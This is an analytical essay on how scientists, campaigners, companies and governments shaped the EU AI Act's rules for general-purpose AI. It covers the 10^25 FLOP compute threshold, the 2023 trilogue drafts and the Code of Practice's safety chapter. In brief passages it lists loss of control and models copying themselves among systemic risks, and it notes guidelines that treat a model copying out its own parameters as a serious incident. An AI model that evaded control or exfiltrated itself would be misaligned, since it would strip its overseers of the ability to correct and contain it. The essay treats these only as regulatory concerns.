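# Scientists' influence on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

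## What the EU rules require and what would show that scientists shaped them

The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems in particular uses, with heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Earlier drafts and letters often call general-purpose models "foundation models".

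The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. Scientists argued over these rules in open letters and technical proposals, and some later helped draft the Code of Practice, which sets out one way for companies to comply. Companies and some governments opposed the scientists' proposals. Because several groups tried to shape the rules, crediting any one of them requires care about what the rules contain and what counts as evidence of influence.

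### Who makes and enforces the rules

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal and must both accept the same final text. They usually agree on it in a trilogue, a closed negotiation with the Commission. Once a law is in force, the Commission can change some details by itself through "delegated acts", if the law gives it that power and neither Parliament nor Council objects.

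The Commission also enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

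### Two tiers of duties

A provider is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk.

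Models with systemic risk form the upper tier. Their providers carry all the duties above and four more, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using the model.
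- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These provisions are short. Article 55 does not specify which evaluations a provider must run, or how low a risk must be before it may release a model. Later documents had to answer those questions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), for example, treat it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or the model itself copies them out. Most of the practical detail went into the Code of Practice.

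### What "systemic risk" means

A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the legal definition, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it does actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that depend on the model. The danger that a model could make biological weapons much easier to build would be a clear candidate.

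The Act's link between systemic risk and the most advanced models is contentious. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that even ordinary models can cause widespread disruption through manipulation, discrimination and false output. They compare the Act with financial regulation, where "systemic" describes failures that cascade between institutions, and find it odd to locate such a risk in the capabilities of a single model. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the concept of systemic risk stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and that it leaves providers to do much of the work of defining the risks.

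Both objections have merit, and Carey's bears directly on influence. If legislators adopt a vague concept, somebody has to define it after the vote, and anyone who wants to shape the rules can do so then, through guidelines and the Code. The scientists who took part at that stage had a chance to decide things that Parliament and Council had left open.

### The compute threshold

Nobody can be sure before a model exists whether it will match the best ones, but its developer can estimate how much computing its training will take. The law therefore relies on that amount, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP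 (a one followed by 25 zeros).

For many language models, a provider can estimate the figure with a simple formula from the Commission's guidelines:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. The formula multiplies by six because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct it. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

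Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the line. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same amount of text lands well above it:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The Commission allows a 30% error in a provider's estimate, which would not change the result for either example.

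Besides the computing in this formula, the legal count includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and producing some artificial training data. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Computing for safety tests or for failed experiments whose results the provider throws away does not count.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is not among the most advanced and should be kept out of the upper tier. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on good safeguards to make this case, because the Commission's view is that a risk under control must still be managed. The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the upper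 tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

Compute is a crude measure, as its defenders admit. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that it tends to rise with capability, that developers can estimate it before training and that outsiders can check it. They want regulators to use it as a first filter, then choose safeguards after studying each model more closely. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that compute used in the main training run had become less closely linked to capability. Developers now get gains from other sources, such as extra computation while a model answers a question. The study suggested setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi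 (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that he expected tens of models to pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but the July 2026 text still has the original figure.

### The legal status of the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to providers in the upper tier.

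A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still meet all its duties under the Act, but it has to use "alternative adequate means" to show that it does. Companies can also sign only some of the code's chapters. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission intends to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. It expects other companies to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information. The Code can therefore serve as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. But following it creates no legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. Only European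 harmonised standards, the formal technical standards due to replace the Code, can do that.

### What would count as evidence of influence

Scientists can influence how much attention a danger gets, whether a rule exists, or what the rule says, and proof of one kind of influence does not prove the others. An open letter may get ministers talking about a danger without changing the law. A campaign may help to keep a chapter in the law while other people decide what goes into it. An expert may settle how providers count FLOP under a law that would have existed anyway.

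The most direct evidence is a lawmaker's statement that a letter or proposal persuaded them. Lawmakers know better than outsiders what they read and when. But politicians benefit from citing a famous scientist to support a position they already held, and have no incentive to admit that a company's lobbyist persuaded them. One person's account is also not enough to explain a text that Parliament and the Council had to agree on.

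A match between a proposal and the law is another kind of evidence. A shared unusual phrase or number is stronger evidence than a shared general demand for "safety testing", which dozens of groups might have made. Even a close match can mislead about who borrowed from whom. Heim and Koessler's paper recommends using a compute threshold to trigger notification and model evaluations, as the AI Act does. But Parliament and Council had reached their agreement on the Act in December 2023, before the paper appeared, and Heim and Koessler describe the Act as an existing example of the approach.

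Timing alone cannot establish that a proposal caused a change, though it can rule the claim out, as it does there. A proposal has to come before the change it supposedly caused, but in a busy negotiation almost any proposal comes before some change. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, in the middle of the legislative process, and Carey credits it with prompting the Commission to react and turning the talks towards foundation models. A scientists' letter from the following months would fit the timing equally well.

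The remaining test is to look for rival causes that could explain the result equally well. This can be hard, as the threshold shows. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to lighten the load on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and one of the Code's chairs, also supported a revision. If the Commission had raised the threshold, either pressure could have explained the change. Ruling out rival causes is also weak evidence on its own, because trilogues take place behind closed doors and outsiders may not know the decisive cause. More than one cause may also have been necessary.

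The four kinds of evidence are more convincing in combination. For one small technical rule, the testimony, wording and timing are all consistent with scientists' influence. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts. For that project, Erben and colleagues recommended that providers count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 contain the same principle in almost the same words, followed by a list of exclusions, and the Commission states there that it took the pool's input into account.

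The phrase could have started with officials, since the AI Office worked closely with the pool, or with the companies and members of the public the Commission had also consulted that spring. On balance, the scientists still seem to have influenced the content of the rules, though on a detail of measurement and through a much less public channel than an open letter. Their influence also had limits. Heim, who co-wrote both studies, and Koessler had argued in 2024 that regulators should count only the main training run, not fine-tuning, but the Commission followed the Act's preamble, which already included fine-tuning.

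## 2021 to 2023: open letters and the systemic-risk rules in the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use, so it was unclear how the rules would apply to a model that could screen job applicants, filter spam and do many other tasks. The Mozilla Foundation later argued that the proposal effectively exempted the developers of such models from several requirements. By December 2023, negotiators had agreed on the two tiers of binding duties. Prominent scientists campaigned for rules of this kind, but often after officials had already written down the main ideas.

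### What lawmakers had settled before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, pointed out the gap during the Commission's public consultation in August 2021. This account comes from an article on the law's history by Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy (Uuk (2026), *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Uuk helped to run FLI's campaign, so he is not a neutral source, though he adds that other groups gave the same warning.

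In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted the first official text on general-purpose AI systems, an article intended mainly to exempt them. Developers would have no duties merely because they put such a system on the market. The duties would fall on whoever adapted it to a high-risk purpose.

In May 2022, while France was reviewing the Slovenian article, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed a replacement in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Providers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. An outside body would also have to take part in assessing each system before it went on sale. FLI's case was partly that hundreds of products might depend on a single system such as GPT-3, and small European firms would be responsible for flaws that only its developer could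 fix. FLI took this economic argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. In October 2022, ten civil society organisations made a similar case in an open letter that FLI published, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot can hardly have influenced it. The member states now wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 28 November 2023, contrasts this with Parliament's later approach of placing duties on the underlying models. The Council had therefore decided before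 ChatGPT that some developers of general-purpose AI should have duties, but had not settled on an upper tier, a definition of systemic risk or a compute threshold.

FLI probably deserves some credit for this change. Politico reported, in an article summarised by NEWS.am, that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial elements over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had lost out. Most people agreed that the group had been effective in Brussels. But FLI was an advocacy group with a network of researchers, and its demands overlapped with those of others. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of FLI's definition of general-purpose AI. The Council's text also left much more for the Commission to decide than FLI had wanted.

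### The pause letter and Parliament's reply

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hundreds of academics, experts and business leaders signed it, including Bengio. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament replied in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. The twelve came from parties ranging from the Greens to the conservative ECR and included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act.

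The members wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns and accepted its "core message" that powerful AI needed significant political attention, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They promised "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. They also called for a global summit on AI, but did not endorse the pause.

This is rare direct evidence that lawmakers had read a scientists' letter and broadly agreed with it, but it does not show that the letter changed their minds. The members said they were rethinking their work because the public now had access to powerful AI and the technology had improved very quickly over the past year. They only "took note" of the letter. It may have made it easier for them to make a public promise, or led them to make one sooner, but they had a reason to act anyway because of ChatGPT.

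Parliament's committees agreed on a text on 11 May (Drake and Peets, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*), and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. The text placed duties on providers of foundation models, who would have to publish information such as a model's capabilities and limitations, its foreseeable risks, the computing power used in training and its test results. They would also have to manage the quality of their data and guard against illegal output. These were permanent rules on how companies develop and document their models. They did not include the temporary halt FLI had asked for, and companies could still train larger models.

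### Researchers on opposing sides

Scientists disagreed about what those rules should be. In a brief published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, Amba Kak, Timnit Gebru and others argued that the Act must cover a wide range of general-purpose AI, not just chatbots. They wanted developers to be held responsible for their data and design choices, regardless of any legal disclaimer. They also warned against narrow tests that companies could treat as a "superficial checkbox exercise". More than 50 people and institutions supported the brief.

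The German non-profit LAION, which produces open datasets for training AI, asked for requirements in proportion to risk and for exemptions for open-source models where appropriate in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. LAION and its supporters, who included the machine-learning researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Bernhard Schölkopf, feared that uniform duties would make it difficult or impossible to develop open-source foundation models in Europe and would leave the continent dependent on a few foreign companies.

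In June, Yann LeCun of Meta and a group of business executives signed a letter against Parliament's draft. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters that the signatories warned of high compliance costs and of companies leaving Europe. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of the letter's organisers, objected that Parliament had moved from regulating risks to regulating a technology. Tudorache answered that the signatories had not read the text carefully and had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest".

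These divisions make it hard to credit scientists as a group with the result. The final Act places duties on developers, as the AI Now group wanted. It also exempts open-source models from some duties and reserves the heaviest ones for a few models, which is closer to LAION's request.

### Where the two tiers came from

Parliament's June text applied to all foundation models. The idea of treating the most important ones more strictly had several sources. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* for heavier duties on "systemic" models only. It modelled this on the Digital Services Act, the EU law that puts extra duties on very large online platforms. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker had proposed three layers of rules. When the Commission orally suggested two tiers at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the digital-rights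 group Open Future noted in *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) that the suggestion resembled its own July paper.

Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, set out a fuller plan in a Council note on 17 October. All foundation models would have basic transparency duties. "Very capable" models would have further duties, as would general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. The Digital Services Act also uses 45 million users as its threshold for a very large platform.

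The Spanish plan contains the clearest sign of researchers' influence in these negotiations, because it credits technical research for a central part of the rules. The presidency explained that nobody yet had tools to predict and measure what very capable models could do, and that "researchers have identified proxies such as the amount of compute used for the training". It called this proxy the result of "very recent research". It gave no number for the compute threshold, but suggested a level that would capture the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025. The scientific community could also alert the planned AI Office to a model below the threshold. The presidency did not name the researchers, so the idea cannot be attributed to any particular group.

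Google opposed both the compute threshold and the extra tier for widely used systems. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned that such thresholds might be poor measures of risk. The extra tier disappeared, while the compute threshold stayed. Google also favoured a code of practice, but the Spanish plan already included a voluntary code of conduct, so the later Code is weak evidence of Google's influence.

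### The self-regulation plan and the scientists' response

The talks broke down on 9 November at a meeting of a Council working group. Several governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). France, Germany and Italy then set out their alternative in a joint paper. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quoted their demand for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, an objection Cédric O had also raised in June.

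In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) attributed the governments' position to pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were developing foundation models in France and Germany. Bareis objected that self-regulation would mean lofty principles without outside checks or sanctions. The German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers, Table.Media reported on 17 November. Ten days later, DOT Europe published a joint statement in which technology associations complained of unclear scopes and definitions. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, however, wanted requirements for foundation models.

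Scientists and campaigners responded within days. On 26 November the science organisation Atomium addressed an open letter to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy. The experts who signed it warned that companies regulating themselves might put profits before public safety (Davies, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, Euronews). Another letter, dated 28 November, went to the German government. The psychologist Gary Marcus signed it and, in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, lists Bengio, Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former member of Parliament Marietje Schaake among the other signatories.

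The signatories of the letter to Germany argued that only a foundation model's provider knows its training data, safeguards and likely weaknesses, so nobody else can deal fully with its risks. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, they added that small companies could not afford the liability and compliance costs of building on an unsafe model. FLI had made much the same economic argument in 2022. One of the letter's supporters, the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst, had also backed LAION's letter. Supporting both was consistent, since a person could want binding rules for dominant models and some protection for open-source work.

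### The December deal and the threshold

The Spanish presidency sent the member states its new compromise on the same day as the letter to Germany. The compromise already included two tiers, binding duties, codes of practice and a definition of systemic risk, so the letter cannot have been the source of any of these. At most, it could have helped keep them in the text despite the three governments' objections.

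The presidency's draft also set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure in the final law, and treated 10,000 business users as a sign of significant reach. The 10^26 figure most likely came from a US executive order on AI, which had used it four weeks earlier. By 6 December, the draft *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and dropped the user threshold. The previous section's example model, with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall in the upper tier under the December threshold but not the November one.

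It is unclear who asked for the lower figure. Parliament had reason to, because it wanted wider coverage, and its negotiators were contributing to the drafts. The 6 December draft, for example, labels a passage on training data as Parliament's proposal. Scientists may have advised on the figure in private.

On 1 December, between these two drafts, Rishi Bommasani, Schaake and three other Stanford researchers publicly proposed a detailed text as a compromise between the negotiators, writing for the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Their proposal did not contain the number. It adopted two tiers "in line with Spain", would have placed models in the upper tier based on their demonstrated impact on society, such as their number of users, and left the AI Office to set the threshold. Bommasani and Schaake, like Bengio, later helped to lead the drafting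 of the Code of Practice.

| | Spanish plan, 17 October | Spanish draft, 28 November | Stanford proposal, 1 December | Negotiators' draft, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the upper tier | Training compute, no figure yet | 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users | Impact on society | 10^25 FLOP |
| Adversarial testing | By outside testers | No duty | By the provider | By the provider |
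| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Adversarial testing returned to the text within days of the Stanford proposal. The timing is consistent with Stanford's influence, but the Spanish plan had contained a stronger version in October, so the negotiators did not need Stanford for the idea. They departed from the proposal on other points. The Stanford group wanted providers to publish most of their information, but Stanford CRFM's later comparison, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), found that the final Act has only one public disclosure specific to general-purpose AI.

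The 6 December draft also added a list of possible systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves. Researchers had long warned about these dangers, but the negotiators seem to have taken the wording from governments. The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU had endorsed at the UK's AI safety summit in November. Much of the rest follows the code of conduct that the G7 had agreed in October. Any influence scientists had on this part of the Act came partly through international diplomacy.

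The negotiators kept the tiers and the figure of 10^25 in a provisional agreement that Euractiv reported on 7 December, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). They reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

### Who prevailed

Some observers saw the deal as a victory for Parliament. Fox (2023), in *Base model regulation in the AI Act*, noted that developers would face binding rules "instead of a mere voluntary commitment", though he also found gaps. The legal scholar Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, congratulated the lawmakers who had "stayed strong" but criticised how they had treated foundation models and open source. Parliament did win on whether there would be binding rules at all, since France, Germany and Italy had asked for self-regulation and did not get it. In mid-November, Benifei had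 already told Mangin of Agence Europe that leaving foundation models to later decisions was "not the desired scenario".

The drafts also support the view that lobbying weakened the duties. In October the Spanish presidency wanted outside testers and independent auditors to examine the most capable models. By 28 November, after the three governments' revolt, it had removed both requirements and described its proposal as containing "only very limited obligations". Companies and governments had pressed for lighter rules during those weeks, and no other comparable group was asking for fewer audits. The text became stricter again in early December, with the lower threshold and the duty to do adversarial testing. Scientists' letters may have contributed to this, but so may Parliament's negotiators, who had wanted stricter rules since the spring and had a vote on the result.

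Critics of the AI industry thought the scientists' warnings helped the industry influence regulators. Bareis argued that leading figures in big technology companies had used an "alarmist and messianic narrative" around ChatGPT to pressure regulators, and the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch said that talk of existential risk served the industry's interests. This is unconvincing as an account of the November dispute, because scientists known for such warnings, including Bengio and Hinton, were then defending rules that much of the industry wanted to remove.

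The charge is stronger when applied to the Act's choice of models. The AI Now group had wanted scrutiny of everyday harms across a broad range of models, but the negotiators required risk assessment only for frontier models. The negotiators' list of systemic risks includes bias and disinformation, yet smaller models that cause these harms fall below the compute threshold.

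## September 2024 to July 2025: scientists as chairs of the Code of Practice

In autumn 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 experts to draft the Code of Practice, which had to supply most of the practical detail missing from the AI Act. Three of them, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Rishi Bommasani, had tried to shape the Act from outside in 2023.

### The chairs and their powers

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. It looked for expertise and an absence of financial interests, and also for a balance of gender and geography. The 13 led four working groups:

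- **Transparency and copyright:** Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert were co-chairs, and Bommasani was one of two vice-chairs.
- **Risk identification and assessment:** Matthias Samwald was chair.
- **Technical risk mitigation:** Bengio was chair.
- **Governance:** Schaake was chair.

Bengio therefore led one of four groups. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the part on technical mitigation covered safeguards, cybersecurity, safety reports and the conditions for halting a model's development or release. The governance part covered outside evaluation, and Samwald's group handled risk identification. The groups worked closely together, and the chairs of the three safety groups issued a joint statement on the final text, so Bengio shares responsibility for all of it. But press reports that treat the Code as Bengio's own work give him too much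 credit.

Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other bodies joined the process, which opened with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants commented on each in meetings or in writing. The first draft drew 354 survey responses and the second 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs also held separate workshops with model providers in every round, because the providers would have to follow the Code. Member states followed the drafting through the AI Board. The Code was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board then assessed it and confirmed it as adequate.

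The chairs decided what went into each draft, but they could not change the Act, make any company sign, approve their own text, or decide which models fell into the upper tier. Even their list of risks was provisional. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office added a note that the list might ultimately belong in its own guidelines.

The statement that the safety chairs attached to the final text indicates what lay outside their control. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon cover many more models, but they could only urge the Commission to fix the threshold. They also asked for regular updates to the Code, a reporting channel for whistleblowers and many more technical staff.

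### What the final safety chapter requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* expands the four short duties in Article 55 into ten commitments. A provider first writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks. For each main risk, the provider defines measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each level.

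Before releasing a model, the provider identifies the risks, works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin because tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must send the AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the day of release.

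The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

The chairs specified in detail how to evaluate a model, but mostly let each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Providers write their own criteria and have to justify them to the AI Office.

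### How two provisions changed

The chairs often explained their changes, so readers can compare the successive drafts to check who gained what. Two duties were especially disputed: assessing large-scale illegal discrimination, and letting outside experts evaluate a model before release.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
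|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Always a systemic risk | Always a systemic risk | On a separate list "for potential consideration" | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add new risk or the provider lacks expertise | For every systemic risk, unless the model is similar to a safe one | Same rule, but limited to model evaluations |

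### Discrimination becomes optional

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft merged automated AI research into loss of control. It kept large-scale discrimination, giving the example of companies widely using a model for important automated decisions that illegally discriminate against large numbers of people.

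Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for assessment of this risk to become optional. The third draft made it optional, leaving only cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control on the list of risks that every provider had to assess.

The chairs gave two reasons. They wanted the list to focus on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which is how the Act defines systemic risk. They also thought that some of the risks they had removed were serious but better handled by other rules, including the Act's provisions on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

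The legal argument is reasonable, but it does not explain why the chairs applied the definition more strictly by March. The definition was the same in December, when they put it first among their criteria for choosing risks and still included discrimination. The change closely matches the request from Google and Microsoft. However, the chairs had also received hundreds of other comments, and they still defended the strict reading in July, when they asked the Commission to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced models. Company pressure probably contributed, though the chairs may also have come to believe the legal argument.

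The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, responded to both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It noted that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but could become more prejudiced against its speakers. The research is a good reply to the claim that discrimination is unrelated to capability, but it is less decisive on the legal point, because a risk that grows with a model's size is not necessarily specific to the most advanced models.

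CDT was more convincing about the other laws. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and a product built on a very advanced model may not count as high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The GDPR applies to personal data, but regulators were still working out case by case when it covers a model. If a flaw originates in the model, the company that builds a product on it may be unable to fix it, as FLI also argued in 2022.

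In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, other groups objected that the draft had also downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission the same month. They argued that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional would narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed, which a voluntary code must not do.

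The final text moved slightly toward the critics' position, perhaps because of their protests. Providers must now look for further systemic risks in five areas, including fundamental rights, and "non-discrimination" is among the examples they "will draw upon". The chairs also added the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of possible sources of risk. But they did not reverse their main decision, which was to remove discrimination from the compulsory list. A provider can still consider discrimination, conclude that it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, and do nothing more about it.

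Some critics argued more broadly that scientists worried about catastrophe had pushed fundamental rights out of the Code. The drafts only partly support this. The chairs listed discrimination alongside loss of control in November and kept both in December, so concern about catastrophe did not require them to drop discrimination. But when they shortened the list, they removed discrimination and kept loss of control. The result favours the dangers that Bengio and Hinton had warned about, even if the scientists did not intend this.

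Some in the industry disliked the list for a different reason. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, had objected to the choice of risks since the first draft. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it welcomed regular updates because they would let companies concentrate on "more immediate concerns" instead of predicting technology years ahead.

### Outside evaluation returns

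In their first draft, the chairs brought back the outside testing that negotiators had dropped from the Act in November 2023. The wording was vague, and the chairs left open when such testing would be appropriate.

Providers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators and that requiring outside assessors might lead to a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted compulsory testing. The chairs said in the second draft that they had tried to meet both concerns. A provider would need outside assessors only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself.

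In March the chairs tightened the rule, making outside assessment the default for every systemic risk that a provider had identified. They delayed the duty until November 2025 in response to continued complaints about the shortage of evaluators. They also let providers reject evaluators who would not protect confidential information.

The final text keeps outside testing as the default but removes the delay. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must introduce no materially different scenario for harm. A smaller version of an existing model might be exempt, but a company's most capable new model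 normally would not be. The second exception is for a provider that starts looking for evaluators early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint suitable ones. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

One change since March favoured the companies. The third draft had required outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text requires only the evaluations. Outside evaluators test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but the provider does not have to involve them in the wider analysis of how harm might occur. They also work from the provider's list of risks, so if a provider decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, no outside evaluator has to test for it.

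After release, the provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

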